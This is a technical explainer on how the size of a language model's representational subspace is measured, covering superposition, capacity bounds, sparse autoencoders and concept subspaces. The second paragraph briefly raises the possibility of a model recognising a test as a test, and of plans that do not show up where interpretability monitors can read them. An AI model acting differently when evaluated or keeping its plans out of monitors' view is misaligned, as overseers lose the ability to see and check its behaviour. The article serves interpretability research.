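# How many concepts a model's representational subspace holds, and how its size is measured

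## What it means to measure the size of a subspace

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. To make a prediction, they compute long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers can often match patterns in the numbers to concepts, meaning things a person could name, such as "spider" or "past tense". Counting the concepts that a given part of a model's internal space holds is harder, partly because researchers use "size" for several different quantities.

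The size of a subspace matters to people who read models' internal states to notice, for instance, that a model has recognised a test as a test. If the part they can read is small, they need to know what lies outside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) described one such readable part of Anthropic's Claude models, the J-space. It has about 25 word-linked directions active at a time and accounts for under a tenth of the total activity by a common measure. They declined to claim that every sophisticated plan must show up there.

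### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from a token's activation vector and adds it to that vector, which is known as the residual stream. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token.

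It would be convenient if each number in the list stood for one property. In language models that is rare, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers look for directions instead. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words: subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. A feature direction, in this sense, is a direction in activation space along which the model is thought to represent one property. When several properties are present, their directions add up:

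x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation, each a is a feature direction and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this sum to state linear representation formally. Linear representation remains a hypothesis about real networks, and some features seem to need more than one direction.

Neurons can respond to more than one feature even when a space isn't crowded. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Any measure of size therefore has to depend on the directions and how they overlap.

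### Superposition

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the space could represent at most d features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks can exceed this limit. A network had to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more feature directions than there are dimensions is called superposition.

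Two features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other, so a readout along one direction also picks up some of the other feature. This seldom does harm if the features are rarely present together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out much of the interference that remains. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks and called it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Four years later, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that there was ample evidence for superposition in networks not built to display it.

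People who define "feature" differently also count different things in the same layer, and more data cannot resolve this. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a person can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third but said they were not very attached to it. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text, so it exists whether or not any model represents it.

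Experimenters can read the feature directions in the toy networks from the weights, but nobody knows the directions in a trained language model, so the researcher has to supply a list of them. This list, called a dictionary, is a fixed set of directions, usually more than there are dimensions. A sparse decomposition approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, at most k, and often requires that no weight be negative. Finding the exact best k directions in a large dictionary would mean trying a huge number of combinations, so in practice a program searches for a good approximate answer.

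### Four questions in one

With these terms in place, "how big is it?" comes apart into four questions.

Storage capacity is the number of concepts a space could represent, whether or not they are ever active together. Garg and colleagues, for example, ask how many features one layer of d neurons can store. The answer depends on how the stored values are read. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that point in opposite directions along a single line, each either on or off. When the features are rarely on, a readout that clips negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, because it fails only when both are on. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they become. So the line holds two usable features with the clipping readout but, at any strict tolerance, none with the linear one. The survey lists seven different quantities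 that the literature calls capacity, so a number quoted without its definition could refer to any of them.

Inventory is the number of different concepts a researcher can name using a particular dictionary or method. It depends at least as much on that dictionary or method as on the network. If a method has one direction per vocabulary token, a researcher can use it to name as many concepts as there are tokens. Doubling the size of a dictionary doubles the number of candidate concepts without changing the model.

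Occupancy is the number of dictionary directions active at one token and one layer, beyond what random directions would yield. The comparison with random directions is needed because extra directions almost always improve a reconstruction a little, even when they have nothing to do with the network, so without it there would be no clear point at which to stop counting.

Share of variance is the fraction of the activations' squared length that a component reproduces, so it is a proportion rather than a count. Squared length is convenient because, by Pythagoras, the squared lengths of perpendicular pieces add up to the squared length of the whole. But squaring makes small components look smaller than they are, since a piece with a tenth of a vector's squared length still has nearly a third of its length. Researchers also usually subtract the average activation before measuring, which can change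 the result completely. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is always either (10, 1) or (10, −1). The first axis carries about 99% of the squared length measured from the origin, but none of it measured from the average, (10, 0). Measuring from the average is better for studying what distinguishes one text from another. Even then, a component's share doesn't measure its importance, since later layers may ignore a large component and depend on a small one.

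These quantities can differ enormously for the same layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that a network in superposition has far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. A count of a few dozen concepts and a count that exceeds the number of dimensions can therefore both be right. The J-space figure of 25 is an occupancy and the figure of under a tenth is a share of variance, so neither measures how many concepts the model can represent.

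### A subspace and a sparse set

In mathematics, a linear subspace is a set of vectors, such as a line or plane through the origin, that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each. Its dimension is the natural measure of its size. People in interpretability often use "subspace" more loosely, for any part of activation space that a method picks out, and some of those parts have no useful dimension.

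The main example is the set of all sparse combinations of a dictionary's directions. If the dictionary is rich enough, its directions span the whole d-dimensional space, so combining any number of them can produce every activation. The linear dimension is then d, whichever such dictionary is used. But combinations of at most k directions with nonnegative weights form only a collection of cones, one for each choice of k directions. If k is smaller than d, these cones have zero total volume, however many there are. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space this way. Their word-linked directions typically span the entire residual stream, and the J-space is only part of it because of the limit k, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

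### Three vectors in the plane

A small example shows how much depends on that limit. Take three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

They span the plane, so their rank, the dimension of their span, is 2. The inventory is 3. We can now try to rebuild the activation x = (−1, 0).

With k = 1 and no negative weights, v₁ is useless because it points opposite to x. The inner product of x with v₂ is 1/2, so the best approximation along v₂ is half of v₂, the point (−1/4, √3/4), which has squared length 1/4. The remainder, (−3/4, −√3/4), has squared length 3/4. By symmetry, v₃ does equally well, so one direction reproduces at most 25% of the squared length of x.

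With k = 2, v₂ + v₃ = (−1, 0), which is exactly x. The share rises from 25% to 100%, although neither the activation nor the dictionary has changed.

The jump comes from the geometry of the sparse set. At k = 1 the set consists of three rays from the origin. They span the plane but cover none of its area, and they do not form a subspace, since the set contains v₂ and v₃ but not their sum. At k = 2 the set consists of three 120-degree wedges, which together fill the plane. The measured size therefore depends partly on k, so anyone who reports a share of variance for a sparse set has to state k.

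The other rules also affect how many directions x needs. If negative weights are allowed, x is −1 times v₁, so one direction is enough. If negative weights are still banned but the dictionary gains a fourth arrow, v₄ = (−1, 0), the rank stays at 2 and the inventory rises to 4, but x needs one direction instead of two. It also becomes unclear how many concepts x contains, because "v₄" and "v₂ together with v₃" describe the same point equally well. This ambiguity arises in dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, and it is a good reason not to equate active directions with concepts.

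The plane example also shows why a random control is needed. With three arrows and k = 1 again, if x is equally likely to point in any direction, the average share that one arrow reproduces is about 71%. The dictionary reaches this high share even though the activations have no connection with its arrows. Turning all three together by any angle would give the same 71%.

The plane's storage capacity also depends on sparsity, as Shi and colleagues and Ivanitskiy and colleagues both illustrate with this same arrangement. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the inner products with the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Clipping the negative values to zero recovers the feature perfectly, so the plane stores three features without error. If all three are active equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active, so no readout can distinguish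 the two cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues let the arrows stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). If at most two colours can be active at once, the salmon is ruled out because it needs all three, and the plane can hold the three features without confusion.

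## How many concepts a space of given dimension could hold

One can measure the size of a language model's layer by how many features it could store, just as a hard drive's size is its capacity regardless of how much is saved on it. This measure has an advantage over the others because people can prove theorems about it. Given the layer's width d and some assumptions about how a network stores and reads features, they can work out how many features fit without examining any particular model.

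### Counting dimensions

Dimensions are the simplest thing to count. Activations may not vary equally along all d of them, so a researcher collects activations from many texts, subtracts their average and runs principal component analysis. This finds perpendicular axes, called principal components, and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. The variance along an axis is its eigenvalue, written λ.

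Rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. A little noise in every direction raises it to d, so researchers more often report how many components together carry a set share of the variance. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports these shares for transformers trained on the output of a simple random process. In one case, the first three components carry 96.7% of the variance just after the attention step, and a single component carries 96.2% just before the output. A 95% cutoff therefore gives a dimension of three at the first point and one at the second, while a 97% cutoff gives four and two.

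The participation ratio needs no cutoff:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio for eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 is 100/66, or about 1.5. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies this measure to the residual stream layer by layer and describes it as the number of equally active dimensions. It is 1 when all the variance lies along one axis and d when the variance is the same along all d axes. Effective rank, which is based on entropy, is about 1.9 for the same three eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the two measures can differ more when there are many small eigenvalues. Small samples also distort both measures. After centring, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions, however wide the model is. *Intention Collapse* (2026) therefore repeats its measurements at sample sizes from 25 to 200 and checks them against methods based on nearest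 neighbours.

None of these measures counts concepts if the model uses superposition. Suppose three independent features vary equally along the three arrows in the plane from the earlier example. The variance is then the same in every direction, and the participation ratio is 2. A hundred such features along a hundred evenly spaced arrows also give 2, because the ratio can never exceed d. The ratio can also fall when the model has lost no features. If one feature becomes strong enough to dominate the variance, the ratio drops towards 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes more generally that participation ratio and effective rank count significant dimensions, not how many features share a neuron.

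Measurements of real models give another reason to distinguish participation ratio from storage capacity. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the participation ratios of two prediction-related subspaces in eighteen models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The ratios did not rise with model width, whereas storage capacity, in theory, rises extremely fast with width.

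### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A d-dimensional space can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If coin flips set each entry of two vectors to +1/√d or −1/√d, both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is an average of d random signs. The signs mostly cancel, so the inner product is typically about 1/√d in size, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096, a common model width.

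The probability that two random unit vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Garg and colleagues add this bound up over all pairs among m vectors. The total is below 1 when m is less than exp(dμ²/4), so some set of m vectors must have no pair that overlaps by more than μ. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, which keeps every angle within six degrees of perpendicular, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling d squares the number, to about 780 million.

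The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the overlaps can get. Any million unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.0156, which is about the typical overlap between two random vectors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that squared overlaps in four families of open language models shrink in inverse proportion to width, as this geometry predicts.

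The cost appears when several features are active. If a readout takes the inner product of the activation with a feature's own direction, it gets

zᵢ + Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over the other active features. Suppose 25 others are active at strength 1 and each overlaps the first by 0.1 with the same sign. The interference is 2.5, which swamps a signal of 1. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, overlaps are smaller and their signs vary, so they partly cancel and the typical interference is √(25/4,096), or about 0.08. If all million features were active, it would be about 16. So the directions fit regardless, but they are only useful if few features are active at once. How much width this takes depends heavily on whether one plans for the worst case or the typical one.

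### Representation and access

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, though researchers often treat the two as the same. Features are linearly accessible if each has a probe, a fixed vector whose inner product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within a tolerance ε. The next layer of a network begins by computing inner products of this kind, so it can use an accessible feature in a single step.

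A feature's probe doesn't have to point along the feature's direction. In one of their examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe to the "cat" direction, so each reads its own feature without error. They also construct a case in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and the probes still work. The overlap between each probe and the other features' directions has to be small. Finding two similar feature directions in a model therefore doesn't show that later layers confuse the two features.

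If the decoding may be nonlinear, the answer comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a simple linear program can recover such a list from random measurements. Applied to features, the program finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover all m strengths exactly whenever at most k are nonzero. A counting argument roughly explains this expression. There are about 10¹²⁵ ways to choose 25 active features from a million, so specifying one choice takes about 415 bits, and the number of bits also grows like k log(m/k).

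Linear access needs more width. Garg and colleagues show that a width d of order k² log m is enough for any fixed error tolerance ε. They pick random directions and use each as its own probe. Keeping the overlap between any two directions below μ takes a width of order (log m)/μ². They set μ = ε/k, so the total error stays below ε even if all k active features interfere with the same sign.

They also prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, because the width d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). The proof uses an m-by-m table of the overlaps between every probe and every feature direction. Each diagonal entry is the overlap between a probe and its own feature, so it has to be close to 1. The rank of the table is at most d, since the probes and feature directions are all d-dimensional vectors. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal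 and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/k, and the same is true within any large enough group of the features.

We can draw a diagram with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere this strongly. Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines such a diagram must contain, implies that some probe overlaps strongly with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input with exactly k of the features whose overlaps share that sign active makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

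Clipping negative readings to zero, as many network layers do, barely changes this requirement. Clipping helped far more in Shi and colleagues' example of two opposite features on one line, but they measured average performance on inputs that rarely have both features on, whereas Garg and colleagues require the right answer for every combination of up to k features.

### The bounds at k = 25 and a million features

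*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) lists the widths of several dozen open models, which can be compared with these bounds. Phi 2 has 2,560 dimensions, Llama 2 7B has 4,096, Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 and Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384. The table uses natural logarithms. Its last column includes constants where the proofs give them and uses a tolerance of 0.5, just small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one.

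| Kind of decoding | Formula | Width before constants | Width with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every combination: sufficient | k log(m/k) | 265 | not specified |
| Linear, every combination: necessary | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 2,058 | not specified |
| Linear, every combination: sufficient | k² log m | 8,635 | about 138,000 |
| Linear, random directions, 1% failure: sufficient | k log m | 345 | about 3,800 |

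With nonlinear decoding, the required width, ignoring constant factors, is a tenth of Phi 2's. For linear access, one worst-case figure is below Llama 2 7B's width and the other is above it, and without the constants we can't tell whether such a model could pass the test. Garg and colleagues' construction for proving sufficiency would need a layer more than eight times as wide as Llama 3.1 405B's. The proof of their lower bound has a condition, which they call "not very consequential", that limits it to tolerances above about 0.28 for these values of k and m. The bound still holds at stricter tolerances, since these can't reduce the required width, but it doesn't get stronger.

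The last row drops the demand that one set of probes work for every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random directions and asks how often the reading fails for any one set of active features. Without noise, the failure rate is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

The dependence on k is linear because random errors grow like √k. In the worst case, where all the errors line up, they grow like k. In simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a slightly sharper version of this estimate came close to the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

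The same formula shows that width mainly limits how many features can be active at once. A layer of 4,096 dimensions can have 26 features active at once if it stores a million, and 19 if it stores a billion. Storing a thousand times as many features therefore lowers the limit by only about a quarter. The figure of 26 is close to the J-space figure of 25 only by coincidence, because it depends on the chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.3, the limit for a million features falls to 9.

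It is unclear whether the typical case or the worst case applies to a trained model. The typical-case guarantee assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. But "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and, as Vompa notes, can have similar directions. That helps when both are present, but a model must also represent "Christmas in July", where Christmas appears without December. Vompa also cites work showing that transformers can in principle do nonlinear sparse decoding step by step over several layers. If language models do this, the requirement might be closer to the first row. Vompa says it is unknown how far they do any of this.

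### Capacity and use in trained models

Guha's paper is the most direct attempt to apply such bounds to trained models. It estimates the overlap a model tolerates as the average overlap between pairs of its token embeddings (the vectors for the vocabulary at the first layer) plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B this is 0.0645, which gives room for about 40 million directions under Guha's formula. Most of the models with overlaps below 0.1 have room for between about 100,000 and 100 billion. Guha considers the formula meaningless for models with larger overlaps, most of which use the same vectors for input and output.

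The argument for the 40 million figure has a weak step. A formula fitted to random vectors allows only 277 directions at an overlap of 0.0645, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training packs directions much more tightly than chance does. But 0.0645 is the upper limit for every pair among the 277 directions, while for the trained embeddings it is the average overlap plus two standard deviations, which many pairs exceed. Measured that second way, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.03, however many there were, so the trained embeddings overlap more than random ones do. Guha's replacement formula comes from arrangements that an optimiser found for at most 32,000 vectors, so 40 million is an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold.

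The result is also extremely sensitive to the estimated overlap. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the formula gives about 8 quadrillion directions for the first and 44 million for the second. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an outlier, calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Guha also states that capacity is a limit set by the geometry and doesn't measure how many features a model has learned.

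A model also has to compute the features it stores. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many probes as neurons, so it can't read out exponentially many features one at a time. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of yes-or-no functions. A layer can represent the outputs of exponentially many of these functions, but under assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d of them. At a width of 4,096, that is about two million, ignoring constant factors.

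The recovery bounds take k as given, and no theorem determines its value. The value used here, 25, comes from word-linked directions in the J-space, so the total number of features active in a layer could well be higher. With k = 100 and the same million features, nonlinear decoding needs a width of about 920, ignoring constant factors. The typical-case formula, which includes constants, gives a width of about 15,300, and only Llama 3.1 405B is that wide among the models mentioned here. Linear access to every combination needs a width of at least 20,000, again ignoring constant factors.

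## Counting concepts with learned dictionaries

Researchers have tried to learn from a layer's activations how many features it stores and how many are active at once, rather than assuming both numbers. They collect activations from many texts and train a program to find a dictionary of directions that gives each activation a sparse decomposition. If each direction stands for one concept, they can count concepts by counting directions.

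### Training a sparse autoencoder

The program is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The SAE learns a vector wᵢ and a number bᵢ for each entry. A negative bᵢ acts as a threshold, so the entry's strength is zero unless x extends far enough along wᵢ. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector to give a reconstruction x̂.

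Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where every direction has length 1. The squared error falls as the reconstruction improves. The other term grows with the total strength of the active entries, so raising λ pushes the SAE to use fewer of them. It also shrinks the strengths of entries that the reconstruction needs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. They could then drop the penalty and fix the number of active entries directly.

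Researchers report three numbers for a trained SAE. The dictionary size is the number of entries, which they choose before training. The number of live entries is how many become active at least once in a large sample of text, ten million tokens for both teams. L0 is the average number of entries active per token, and it depends heavily on λ or k.

### How the counts grew

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on a late layer of GPT-4. The last column shows the number of live entries, calculated by multiplying their figures.

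| Model | Dictionary size | Dead entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

For Claude 3 Sonnet, each larger dictionary had more live entries, but a smaller share of its entries were live. That share also depends on how the dictionary is trained, so its fall doesn't show that the model was running out of concepts. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead entries in their own SAEs until they changed the initialization and added a loss term that revives dead entries.

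"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also gives no natural size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. It fits a formula for how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. With 32 entries active at a time, the formula implies that halving the part of the error that depends on dictionary size takes about 70 times as many entries. Even the 16-million-entry SAE left out much of what GPT-4 uses. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

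All three Claude SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. L0 has no random control and counts a barely active entry the same as a strong one, so an L0 of 300 is not an occupancy of 300. It is also hard to read as a count of concepts, because Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Directions to Regions* that, on average, they could not see an interpretation for 75% of an SAE's active entries directly from the context.

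The capacity bounds are another reason for caution, because they make it doubtful that the next layer could read every one of these entries separately with a linear probe. With 300 active features and 12 million in total, Vompa's typical-case formula requires a width of about 52,000, more than three times that of Llama 3.1 405B. This calculation assumes every active feature is at full strength, which is too pessimistic if many are weak, and Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width.

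### Splitting and combining

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's "true" features, in which case the number of live entries would eventually settle. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

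They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted entries by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary, with a cutoff of 0.7.

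Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where that entry was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing concepts, and a count based on it would have been too low.

The other 879 entries mostly repeat information already in the smaller SAE, often in finer pieces. This is called feature splitting. In an earlier example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small SAE had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text, so the count rose from one concept to three.

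Larger SAEs also combine concepts, because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents colour and shape with three values each, along perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary of six entries can rebuild "blue" plus "square" exactly with two entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of nine entries, one for each pairing, can rebuild the same activation with a single "blue square" entry at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The nine-entry dictionary therefore has a lower training loss, although the model represents only six values.

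To look for combinations in a real SAE, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions from an average of about four entries. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct SAE entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

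The evidence that dictionary entries are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The four wrong answers in each question were random entries, so a loose match in topic was often enough to pick the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may share a component with "scientist" and still have a part that no combination of simpler concepts supplies. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, with dictionaries far smaller than those trained on Claude and GPT-4.

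Even at a fixed size, the learned dictionary may not be unique. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. The count can also be too low or too high, because one entry may respond to several unrelated concepts and several entries may duplicate one concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports both problems.

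Across Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 SAEs, the dictionary grew 128-fold, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. All eight used the same sparsity penalty, and a different penalty would have given a different L0, so this narrow range doesn't establish how many concepts are active at once.

### Concepts that form curves

So far each concept has had a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler features that vary independently or are never active together. A plane in activation space that holds latitude and longitude, for example, would be reducible if the two varied independently. A space that holds breeds of dog would be reducible if each breed had its own direction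 and only one was active at a time.

Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Experiments that changed the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

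"Day of the week" could count as one concept, or as seven if each day is separate. The circle that represents the days takes up two dimensions, and a third encodes how strongly the feature is active. An SAE may use any number of dictionary entries to represent this feature.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how far this could distort a count. A manifold here is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape along which a feature varies. Their simplest model has no manifolds, and every feature is either on or off. An SAE with N entries then does best by giving one entry to each of the N most common features, so each live entry corresponds to one feature.

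A circle changes the calculation. SAEs trained on points from a circle covered it with overlapping arcs, one per entry, and reconstructed it a little better each time they had more entries to use. For a common circle, this small gain can be worth more than finding a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n entries falls in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only like

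N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many entries yield only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features, and the other 97 million entries went to that one manifold.

It is an open question whether this happens in real SAEs. β was about 0.05 in experiments with hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary, as it does in Engels and colleagues' calendar circles, extra entries stopped helping after about two per dimension. A circle would then take about four entries, a small error in a count of millions. They also checked Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found few entries with nearly identical directions, which would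 be common if many entries shared a manifold.

Their estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, is less helpful. They infer it from how often Gemma Scope's entries are active, using slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 on a logarithmic plot. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. The best evidence against severe distortion is therefore the experiment with varying distances, though it used artificial data.

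### How many dimensions one concept takes

One can also start with a known concept and ask how much of the space it occupies. The usual method is to train a linear classifier, for example to separate texts about birds from other texts, and treat its weights as the concept's direction. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* that this direction varies with the data and the training run. They trained 1,000 classifiers per concept on different random samples and modelled the resulting vectors as a cloud. The cloud doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies, because part of its spread comes from the sampling and their model of the cloud allows independent spread in every dimension.

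*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes a stricter test based on retention and leakage. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier trained to recover the concept from activations projected onto a candidate subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of another classifier trained on what is left after removing that subspace. A subspace contains the concept if retention is high and leakage is low, and it is compact if it does this with few dimensions.

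Measuring only retention can mislead, because the rest of the activation may also encode the concept. Naowarat and colleagues used an ordinary classifier and an erasure method called LEACE to find where BERT, an older language model, represents the gender of the person in a short biography. Each method produced a one-dimensional subspace from which gender was as easy to recover as from the whole activation, so retention alone would have suggested that either one was "the" gender direction. But after they removed the classifier's direction, a new classifier could still recover gender from the rest, whereas removing LEACE's direction left almost nothing about gender to recover.

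They found a harder case in HuBERT, a model of recorded speech. They estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. None of the five estimation methods produced a subspace that contained speaker identity well. LEACE gave nearly ideal results when the same speakers were used for estimation and testing, so the subspace had fitted those particular voices. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers helped only a little at 40 dimensions. Containment kept improving as they raised the number of dimensions to 700, but the subspace also captured more information about which speech sounds the person was making.

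Speaker identity therefore has no single measured size. Forty dimensions are enough to tell 40 known speakers apart, but even hundreds don't fully capture speaker identity for new speakers. Results were much better for speech sounds, but that test was easier because the same 39 sounds appeared in every part of the data. A compact speaker subspace may still exist, since Naowarat and colleagues tried only LEACE on the larger group of speakers. But the same problem could arise for any concept with an open-ended list of values, such as faces or places.

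*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) studies concepts that have several values, using affine subspaces, which are linear subspaces that may be shifted away from the origin. The shift helps if all the values of a concept share an offset. The paper evaluates a recovered subspace by its precision (how much of it lies within the concept) and recall (how much of the concept it covers). Reporting both matters because the entire activation space would have perfect recall.

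Shafran and colleagues divide the activation space into regions rather than using one subspace for all of it. Each region has a centre and a 10-dimensional subspace that describes how activations vary around that centre. An activation is then described mostly by its region and its position within that region. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers several film genres, and another covers the word "National" in different contexts. A broad concept such as emotions spans several neighbouring regions.

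The researchers set every region to ten dimensions, so that number doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept takes. They also chose the number of regions. As they raised it from 1,000 to 32,000, the regions became narrower, much as SAE entries split when the dictionary grows. In Gemma 2 2B, the regions increasingly gathered around particular tokens, while most of those in Llama remained broad even at 32,000.

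### Counting for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. A count can then be useful even if it isn't canonical. Two researchers who apply the same SAE to the same texts get the same L0, which they can use to compare layers or kinds of text.

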